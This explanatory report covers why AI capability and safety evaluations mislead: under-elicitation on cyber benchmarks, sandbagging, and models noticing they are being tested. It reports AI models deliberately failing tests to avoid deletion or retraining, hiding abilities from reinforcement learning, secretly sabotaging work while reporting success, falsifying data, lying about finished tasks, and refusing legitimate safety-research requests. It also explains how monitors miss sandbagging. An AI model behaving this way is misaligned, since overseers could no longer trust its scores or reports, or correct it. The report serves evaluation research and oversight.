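In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests, some of which asked models to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. No model did very well, and Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning or testing the string first.

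Their own system, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, Python and a debugger, and checked automatically whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, so it is possible to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the tools. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, after a repair |
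|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | not available |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, better crash detection | not tested | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (better crash detection) | 0.32 (better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

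On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from giving the model tools and letting it reason at length. With Meta's old prompt, the model scored only 0.20 after 20 attempts, and all of its successes were partial solutions. On the memory corruption tests, Naptime was hardly better than the old prompt after one attempt but much better after 20. Better crash detection alone had doubled the old prompt's score.

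The last column corrects a fault that raised scores instead of lowering them. Some of the generated programs had a much easier way to crash than the one Meta intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Google's headline comparison for these tests, from 0.24 to 0.76, used the uncorrected figure. It also started from the best earlier score rather than GPT-4 Turbo's own published score of 0.16. The corrected gain is smaller but still large.

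Meta's prompt also never said that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's buffer overflow score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They did not conclude that these models were dangerous. They thought the models still needed substantial progress before they could help professional security researchers much, since real work includes deciding where to look in a large system. Meta's practical judgement may therefore have been right, even though its scores were poor evidence for it.

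The other case involved a safety evaluation by Google DeepMind, which tested its Gemini 1.0 models on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises, and reported that they solved 24 of 81 tasks. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported that an agent built at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had solved 81 of 85 using well-known techniques. The agent wrote down a thought before each action, could take 30 turns instead of the usual 10, had common hacking tools already installed, and made up to five attempts at each task.

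The jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of elicitation, because Turtayev and colleagues used newer OpenAI models and a slightly different set of tasks. Their own results for GPT-4o give a fairer comparison. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt with the basic scaffold, and 79 with five attempts when it did both the planning and the acting in the improved scaffold. Since the model and tasks were the same, the 53 additional successes came from the improved scaffold and the extra attempts.

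The gain came from several changes together. Turtayev and colleagues started from 81 solved tasks and removed one part of the set-up at a time. Going back to 10 turns lowered the total by four tasks, and dropping either the planning step or the extra software lowered it by three. Among changes to the scaffold, going back to the old way of reading the model's commands caused the largest drop, eight tasks. A tester who makes several such modest choices badly can miss most of what a model can do. The benchmark's creators had expected something like this, and *InterCode* (2023) explains that such exercises need trial and error and that neither people nor AI agents can usually solve one in a single attempt.

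Turtayev and colleagues also worried about contamination, because an agent sometimes guessed answers that belonged to other tasks. They asked it to submit answers without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Even if memorisation explains all nine, the agent solved at least 72 others. But this check would miss a model that had memorised the method but not the answer, and they did not claim to have settled the question.

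### How much difference do scaffolds and computing make now?

Weak testing still hides ability, even though models have improved a great deal since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two weeks of staff work on a better scaffold for a leading model, with new instructions and more tools. The model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new scaffold, it also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed with the old one.

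AISI found a larger effect on SWE-bench, where in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with a basic scaffold. New models with a basic scaffold had not caught up with the previous generation's best agent. A released model could therefore gain about as much from other people's software as from a new generation of training. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of such gains, but an allowance based on a year with little improvement would be too small for a year like 2024.

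Token limits have become a bigger source of error. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed a result, because models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. AISI and Irregular then reran some of their private cyber tests with much higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

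Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. As an example, AISI suggested that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would take the model to about 41%. A developer with a 35% threshold could then find the model below it by stopping at 50 million tokens, or above it by continuing to 200 million.

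At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At that average price, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a company that trains leading models can easily afford. But harder tasks can cost far more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* cites a test of rebuilding software from scratch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

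A fixed token cap distorts scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time *t* a skilled person would need, roughly as *t*^*b*, with *b* between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Under a low cap, agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, which are often the most worrying ones. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

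AISI also estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the leading models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task takes 12 hours. In a later update, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far outperformed its earlier trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the lower cap, so these tests are too easy to establish an upper limit on those models' abilities at any token budget.

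McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect holds outside cybersecurity. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets on five benchmarks and measured the gain over the largest budget that published tests typically allow:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Usual limit in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
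|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software bugs and features | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

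Extra tokens raised scores little on the two software benchmarks because testers already used large budgets. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, but a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak or missing. Someone testing biological knowledge therefore can't tell from the cyber results whether a larger budget would help. The FrontierMath average is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

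Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6.4 to 17.3 points. The gain depended partly on whether the tester told the model that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. This is a sensible way to look for an upper bound, but it can exaggerate what a user would get. Models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, especially on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, extra submissions may also have let models guess the unstated requirements that made some tasks unfair.

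Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets, particularly on hard tasks. A cap that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and a developer that leaves its test unchanged to keep results comparable will underestimate progress. AISI's estimate of the rate of recent progress on cyber tasks was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

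Testers can reduce the problem by plotting success against budget and checking whether the curve is still rising at the cut-off. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models tested at different budgets showed no plateau. In later data on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A plateau like that supports an inability argument much better than a single low score does, but it isn't proof, because a time limit or poor summaries of earlier steps can also flatten a curve.

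AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do. In December 2025 it said it often could not train the models it tested, did not use as much computing power as possible, and did not always build a special scaffold. Government testers are among the best-equipped outsiders, so many published results probably have the same weakness.

### When the model holds back

People who attribute a low score to under-elicitation assume that the model was trying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities, which may mislead developers and auditors about the harm it could do. Open refusals are a smaller problem because testers can see and count them, as OpenAI did in its biology test. Sandbagging is harder to detect because the wrong answers look like honest mistakes.

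Early experiments showed that models could underperform on purpose when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical paper on research into AI scheming, describes the work of van der Weij and colleagues, who introduced the term "sandbagging" to AI research in 2024. They told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, and it answered the same questions correctly under other instructions. A dishonest developer could use this ability to fail selectively, but the experiment did not show that any model would choose to do so itself.

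In a second study described there, the model underperformed though nobody had ordered it to. It was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it had without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

By 2025, testers had found similar sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, while taking a chemistry exam, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but turned in a failing exam, although no one had told it to protect itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed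 to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 and that the goals in its instructions made a significant difference. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also often recognised that it was being tested.

In the o3 and GPT-5 tests, at least, the scenario gave the model a reason to fail. It is hard to say how often a model would have one in an ordinary capability evaluation. In principle it would, because developers publish policies under which a high score leads to more restrictions, and models may read about those policies in training. But AISI used an AI monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and acted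 differently.

If a monitor searches *N* independent records and finds no cases, the true rate is probably below roughly 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. For 2,700 records, that is about 0.11%. This assumes the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*N* × *d*), so a monitor that catches one case in ten could miss a rate of about 1.1%. If it catches nothing, the search sets no limit.

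### How well does detection work?

In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being caught by the company's monitors when testers pushed it to evade them (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI stressed that these tests were adversarial, and it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, if a model can sandbag undetected, finding no sign of sandbagging in its written reasoning is weak evidence that it did its best.

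A low score is hard to interpret partly because testers rarely know what the model could have scored. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging means falling short of a model's true ability, which may be unknown. The paper gets around this with harmless data-analysis questions. The model is told that a high score will mark it as capable of falsifying research and lead to a procedure that removes this capability and damages others. If a model that can answer the questions then starts to fail them, that shows it is willing to sandbag. The test can reveal this tendency, but it can't show whether the model held back on a particular biology or cyber test.

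AISI has tried to detect deliberate failure with an AI monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers, and with a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. With small models, the monitor got worse as tasks got harder, while the probe kept working. With a larger model on a complex task that involved tools, both became less accurate. Monitors in particular confuse deliberate failure with honest error, and models make more honest errors on hard tasks. Detection is therefore weakest on the kind of task that matters most for a dangerous-capability threshold.

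Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the most demanding trial, a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team trained five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models had the hidden ability. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

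In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got only two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

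The result may be too pessimistic about present models. The red team built the sandbagging in directly, as a dishonest developer might, so the models did not need to reason their way to it, which would have left a trace. Five models in the main contest and one blue team are also too few to estimate an error rate. But the false accusations suggest that a regulator relying on methods like these could hold back safe models and approve one that was sandbagging.

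In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of Mythos, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model would struggle to hide major sandbagging across so many different tests with known baselines. A model that writes excellent attack code in ordinary work and then fails beginners' hacking exercises would look strange. The argument is weaker for a small, selective shortfall. If the model sits just above a threshold, losing a few points on one test is enough to change the decision, and the loss may look like noise.

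### Training as a check, and where it fails

Taylor and colleagues had much more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every case. One example can't teach a model biology or programming, so if the score jumps after so little training, the model must already have had most of the ability. This is why training on the task is now the standard check.

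Training on examples doesn't reliably show whether a model was holding back, because honest models sometimes improved too. An example may show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, which would fix ordinary under-elicitation. For an inability argument, the trained model's score is the one to compare with the threshold, whichever problem the training fixed. The cause still matters for the rest of the safety case, since a model that deliberately failed one test may also have misled the people who tested its behaviour.

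The training example has to come from the test on which the model is sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on other tasks, the hidden ability did not reliably return. Training them not to refuse didn't work either. This is a problem for the most dangerous capabilities, because there may be no correct example to train on. Nobody has a ready answer for how to design a new kind of pathogen, and writing one would be dangerous. Testers have to train on safer proxy tasks and hope that the effect carries over.

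Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. This needs no worked examples, but it gives the model some control over its own training data. In a common version, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts. If every attempt gets the same low score, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from its rewards.

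A model could hide an ability from reinforcement learning by never producing a good attempt. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this on tests of biosecurity and AI research. The models kept these abilities hidden through further reinforcement learning while still performing well on related tasks. Earlier experiments with password-locked models had been more encouraging, because reinforcement learning had mostly recovered the hidden abilities. A flat learning curve could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it avoided showing it.

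Supervised training, in which the model copies correct examples, quickly brought the hidden abilities back. Monitors also caught the models that Jang and colleagues had built, so simple forms of this behaviour are detectable. Jang and colleagues also found that some current leading models would reason about holding back in training if they had enough information about their situation. The models seemed able to form such a plan but not much inclined to carry it out. That is reassuring about today's models, but their inclination could change with the next round of training.

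Outside testers often can't run this check because they seldom get the access needed to train a company's model. Developers can run it themselves. A claim that no further training could bring out a capability is much stronger if they say what they trained the model on, for how long, and with how many correct examples.

### Does the same fault affect other developers?

Weak elicitation is a flaw in the test, and many developers use similar tests. AISI showed that a cap of 2.5 million tokens hides ability on long cyber tasks, which makes any low score on those tasks with a similar cap doubtful, whoever built the model. The size of the error varies between models, but B can make a first estimate from its own records. Suppose its model solved 40 tasks out of 100, and 25 of the 60 failures ran out of tokens. More tokens alone could then raise the score to 65% at most. If the threshold is 70%,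 B can still argue that its model lacks the ability, though better tools or more attempts might prove otherwise. If the threshold is 60%, B has to rerun those 25 tasks with a higher cap.

Sandbagging depends on what a particular model learned in training and on whether it has a reason to fail. Apollo found different rates of deception even between o3 and GPT-5, two models from the same company. Apollo's finding about an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not establish that the released version behaves the same way, let alone another company's model. Still, these cases make it less plausible that any leading model is incapable of sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that even open models several generations behind the leaders can do it when prompted.

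Detection failures are easier to generalise from one lab to another. If lab A discovers that its monitor missed deliberate underperformance, lab B should have less confidence in a clean result from a similar monitor, even if B has no evidence that its own model held back. Extra testing effort that raised A's score may raise B's too, but if A trains its model on correct examples and finds no hidden ability, B still has to train its own model the same way to check for it.

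## What do tests of behaviour show if the model knows it is being tested?

In a propensity evaluation, testers usually put the model in an invented situation and watch how it behaves. A model that can deliberately fail an exam can also choose to behave well in a test, so if it recognises the test, its good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it would act in a real job. Researchers call recognising a test *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it.

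Three claims each need their own evidence: that the model noticed the test, that it behaved differently because it noticed, and that the safety result is therefore wrong. There is less evidence for the second claim than for the first, and less still for the third.

### How do testers know what a model suspects?

Most published rates of test awareness come from the model's written reasoning, where a second AI model reads each transcript and marks remarks such as "this could be a test". The rate depends heavily on which remarks are counted. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples, but showed awareness that its *alignment* (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested in only 14%. OpenAI tracks the broader habit, which it calls *metagaming*, and suggests treating tests where it appears much like contaminated ones.

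Testers who read a model's reasoning will miss any awareness of being tested that it doesn't write down, so they can also show it transcripts and ask which came from tests. O'Brien reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

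A model that can recognise a test when asked whether it is in one may not consider the possibility otherwise, and the question itself encourages suspicion. Testers also need to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test, because a model that called everything a test would identify every test correctly.

Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it knows it is being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built probes from contrasting sets of prompts and used a second tool that translates internal activity into words. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), these methods found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. With a newer translation tool, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. But a probe only detects a pattern of activity, and the pattern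 for "test" may overlap with the one for "fiction" or "strange request".

None of these methods can show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To show that, testers have to change the suspicion and keep everything else the same. They can edit the model's reasoning partway through a task and let it continue, or they can *steer* the model, which means strengthening or weakening a chosen pattern in its internal activity as it runs. Both techniques need access that ordinary users don't have, and both may change more than the suspicion.

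### Which models notice?

Apollo Research has tested a series of OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI reported the rates below for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each rate is the share of samples in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated.

| Model tested in 2026 | Rate | Comparison models in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 22.1% | GPT-5.4, 17.3%; GPT-5.3 Codex, 11.7% |
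| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 16% | GPT-5.5, 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, 27.7% (compare with 41.1%) |

The rate rose with GPT-5.5, fell with Sol and rose again with Astra. GPT-5.5 has three different rates, probably because Apollo used different versions of the model, reasoning settings or mixes of tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Even the fall for Sol is hard to interpret, because Apollo could not tell whether the model was less aware or just said less about it.

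Other testers found different rates. AISI found that Sol showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of runs where it was doing AI safety research in a simulated company, and in 9% of runs that began partway through an act of sabotage.

The same happened with Chinese models. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, reported a rate of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Neo had adapted an Anthropic test in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, gives rates of 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neo attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, not better alignment.

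Kimi K2.6 voiced suspicion 60% of the time in one lab's test but at most 10% of the time in another's. In the second test, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) ran many companies' models through an invented research project 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, but no model from outside Google did so in more than two.

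Smaller open models rarely mention tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports 3,000 answers from each of six such models to prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and most of the rest were ambiguous. No model adapted its strategy to the test in more than six of its 3,000 answers. Training seems to make some difference. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.5% before instruction training to 3.7% after the first stage of that training.

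In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reported a much larger rise in an experimental OpenAI model, from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions as reinforcement learning continued. In a separate, short training run, awareness still went up after researchers removed the examples that mentioned evaluation. Hobbhahn concluded that any developer who trains modern models this way should expect this by default.

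Faults in a test can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.6 during training and found real signs of this awareness in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some came from tasks that the model thought were broken, such as one with an empty database and another that asked it to prove a theorem it believed was false. OpenAI likewise found much more metagaming in impossible coding tasks. Repairing broken tasks may therefore make a model less suspicious as well as making its score more accurate.

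### Does noticing change what the model does?

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research built 26 tests of covert behaviour such as lying, sabotage and sandbagging. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such behaviour. The share of o3's runs with a covert action fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also at least doubled how often o3 showed awareness of being tested, so the model might have learned to behave well only in tests. Apollo Research acknowledged that this complicated the results.

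The researchers therefore edited o3's reasoning. Removing the model's suspicions of a test from transcripts that contained them raised covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such thoughts from elsewhere into transcripts that lacked them lowered covert actions from 24.5% to 18.6%. So thinking about tests reduced o3's misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. Hobbhahn suggested that the model may have been weighing several considerations, or that deleting the visible thoughts may have left some hidden awareness.

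Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering. Its researchers picked internal features that had become more active during alignment training, including some for "fake or suspicious content" and for fiction. When they suppressed some of these features, the model talked about tests much less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thought this was what one would expect if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but said questions about causality remained. Steering might have weakened some of the model's good habits along with its suspicion. Anthropic later suppressed awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as well, and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

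Other results show no such effect. Across all of Apollo's tests of GPT-5, the runs with spoken awareness had fewer covert actions, but differences between the tests explained this. Suppose one test is obviously artificial and gives little reason to lie, while another is realistic and tempting:

| Test | Aware runs | Covert actions | Unaware runs | Covert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 40 | 2 (5%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
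| Realistic | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both together | 50 | 4 (8%) | 150 | 21 (14%) |

In this invented example, awareness makes no difference in either test, but it appears to when the figures are combined. A developer therefore has to compare aware and unaware runs separately for each test.

Lynch and colleagues compared runs of a single test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment in the invented project, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly sabotaged the work, for example by replacing a file with zeros and reporting success. It did so in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and four of the eight where it didn't. Twenty runs are too few to establish a difference, but the results don't suggest that the model behaves well once it suspects a test.

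A model may also notice a test but misjudge its purpose, in which case it can't tailor its behaviour to the test very well. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured.

Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where it seemed to have internet access by accident, and didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked this out, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. AISI was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case. That explanation would not be very reassuring, since other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulated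 ones in earlier incidents.

### Is the effect large enough to change a safety claim?

Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *q* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r* its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

*m* = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If the model treats real work as real, *r* is the rate that matters after release. The most pessimistic assumption is that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Then *q* = 0, and

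*r* = *m* / (1 − *a*).

If the model suspects a test half the time, its real rate of misbehaviour could be twice the measured rate, and if it suspects one 95% of the time, the real rate could be 20 times as high. These figures hold only if the runs in which it suspects a test are otherwise like the rest.

The effect in o3 was milder. When it suspected a test, its rate was about 55% of its rate without those thoughts, so the correction would have less than doubled the result even if o3 had suspected a test in every run. If the same ratio held after the anti-scheming training, the 0.4% would become about 0.7%, still far below the original 13.0%. But the trained model may have been more sensitive to tests than the original, and the calculation leaves out any awareness that the editing failed to remove.

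The result of a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 also holds under a similar check. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. In 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it was in an alignment test, and in some of these it identified the test as one for sandbagging. Even if every mistake came from the other 48%, the model's accuracy on those samples was about 99.2%, assuming each sample counted equally. The high score therefore did not depend on the samples in which the model voiced awareness of being tested.

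Apollo's results for Astra are harder to judge. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra's true rate to match Sol's 36%, it would have to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs and falsify no data in any of those. That could happen, because the runs all repeated one scenario, and a model that recognises a scenario once may well recognise it almost every time. Apollo had three days for its tests, and for two of them it had fast access to a version of Astra whose reasoning Apollo could read. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

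Apollo had reached much the same view of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found nothing egregious in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs showed so much explicit awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. In its May 2026 paper, Apollo argued that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and materially affects any *black-box* test, in which they see only the model's inputs and outputs.

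Developers have been more willing to use the results with a correction. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The blogger Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this was not distorting the results much "yet", and predicted that later models would notice more and say less. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding jobs, Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol but voiced awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every job where either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

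So spoken awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement, but unspoken awareness could. In 54,218 jobs, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. Unspoken suspicion would account for the whole difference if it had stopped Astra from misbehaving in 39 jobs, or 0.07% of them. Astra would have to become suspicious in the same jobs where it would otherwise have misbehaved. That would be unlikely if suspicion were random, but a job may look like a test because it offers an opportunity to break the rules.

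How much awareness matters therefore depends on the claim. A large difference between two models on the same test can still be meaningful despite considerable awareness, but a few runs affected by awareness can undermine a claim that some disaster is rarer than one in 10,000. Awareness generally casts less doubt on bad results than on good ones. GPT-5.5 voiced more awareness of being tested than its predecessors, yet it lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4. It would need some reason to behave worse in a test than in real work, such as a belief that nothing in the test was real.

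A claim that a model behaves well can depend on an argument that it is unable to do something. As part of its safety argument for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* claims that the model is unable to undermine the alignment assessment, and it discusses evaluation awareness under that heading. If testers have underestimated what the model can do, this claim becomes weaker too.

### More realistic tests

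The most obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol used *deployment simulation*. OpenAI takes conversations in which its staff gave real jobs to earlier models, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next turn. Another AI model simulates the tools, so a command to delete a file gets a plausible response but deletes nothing. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and simulated versions and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

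This is a good result, because a judge that sees both versions side by side has an easier task than a model that sees only one. Still, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about one run in ten. The method also tests only situations that resemble past work. It can estimate how often a model oversteps in ordinary coding, but it may never include the rare opportunities to do something catastrophic that invented scenarios are meant to test.

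Anthropic similarly gave Opus 4.6 9,000 past requests from its own programmers and found no sabotage. By the rule used earlier for AISI's records, this suggests a true sabotage rate below about 0.03% for work of that kind, if the check missed nothing.

Making an invented scenario realistic takes a lot of work, and a model with outdated knowledge can still treat an accurate scenario as fake. Hobbhahn described a test that involved the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model responded that neither o4 nor o5 could exist and that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to rewrite the whole scenario.

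Developers also use AI models to help build tests, and the models sometimes refuse. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write a program that would disguise test prompts as ordinary use. It refused, saying this would undermine safety evaluations, although Anthropic meant the program to improve them. Anthropic checked the model's internal activity for signs that this was a false excuse and found none. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, down from around 60% for earlier models.

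### Deeper access for evaluators

Apollo's other remedy is to let outside evaluators see and change more of the model. It asks for the model's full written reasoning, the ability to train it further, and versions with fewer built-in safeguards. It also asks for access to the model's internal activity, so that evaluators can look for signs that it knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, and for any steering tools the developer uses to suppress that awareness. Apollo's general position is that outside evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

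Evaluators have often been unable to read the reasoning of every model they needed for a comparison. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's because it could not read Sol's reasoning at the time. When AISI tested Sol, it could read Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models. In both cases, the lack of access prevented a comparison that would have helped readers judge the result.

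Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from the access it asks for. But the experiments on o3 and Sonnet 4.5 support its case, since they would have been impossible without such access. Companies have reason to worry about leaks, and Apollo suggests doing the most sensitive work in isolated, protected environments.

Access would not solve everything, because nobody yet knows how much unspoken awareness the probes miss, and a steered model differs slightly from the one customers will use. Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to reduce awareness might only make it less visible. If a developer trained a model until it stopped mentioning tests, the published rate of awareness would look excellent, but the model might still recognise tests as often as before.

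### What can another developer borrow?

Developer B can't assume that its model recognises tests as often as A's does. The rates Apollo measured rose and fell between successive OpenAI models, and Kimi's varied at least sixfold between two tests. B also can't assume that awareness affects its model's behaviour by the same amount. Suspecting a test made o3 behave better but seemed to make little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even within one company, a good result for one model isn't enough to judge the next. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, but still noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

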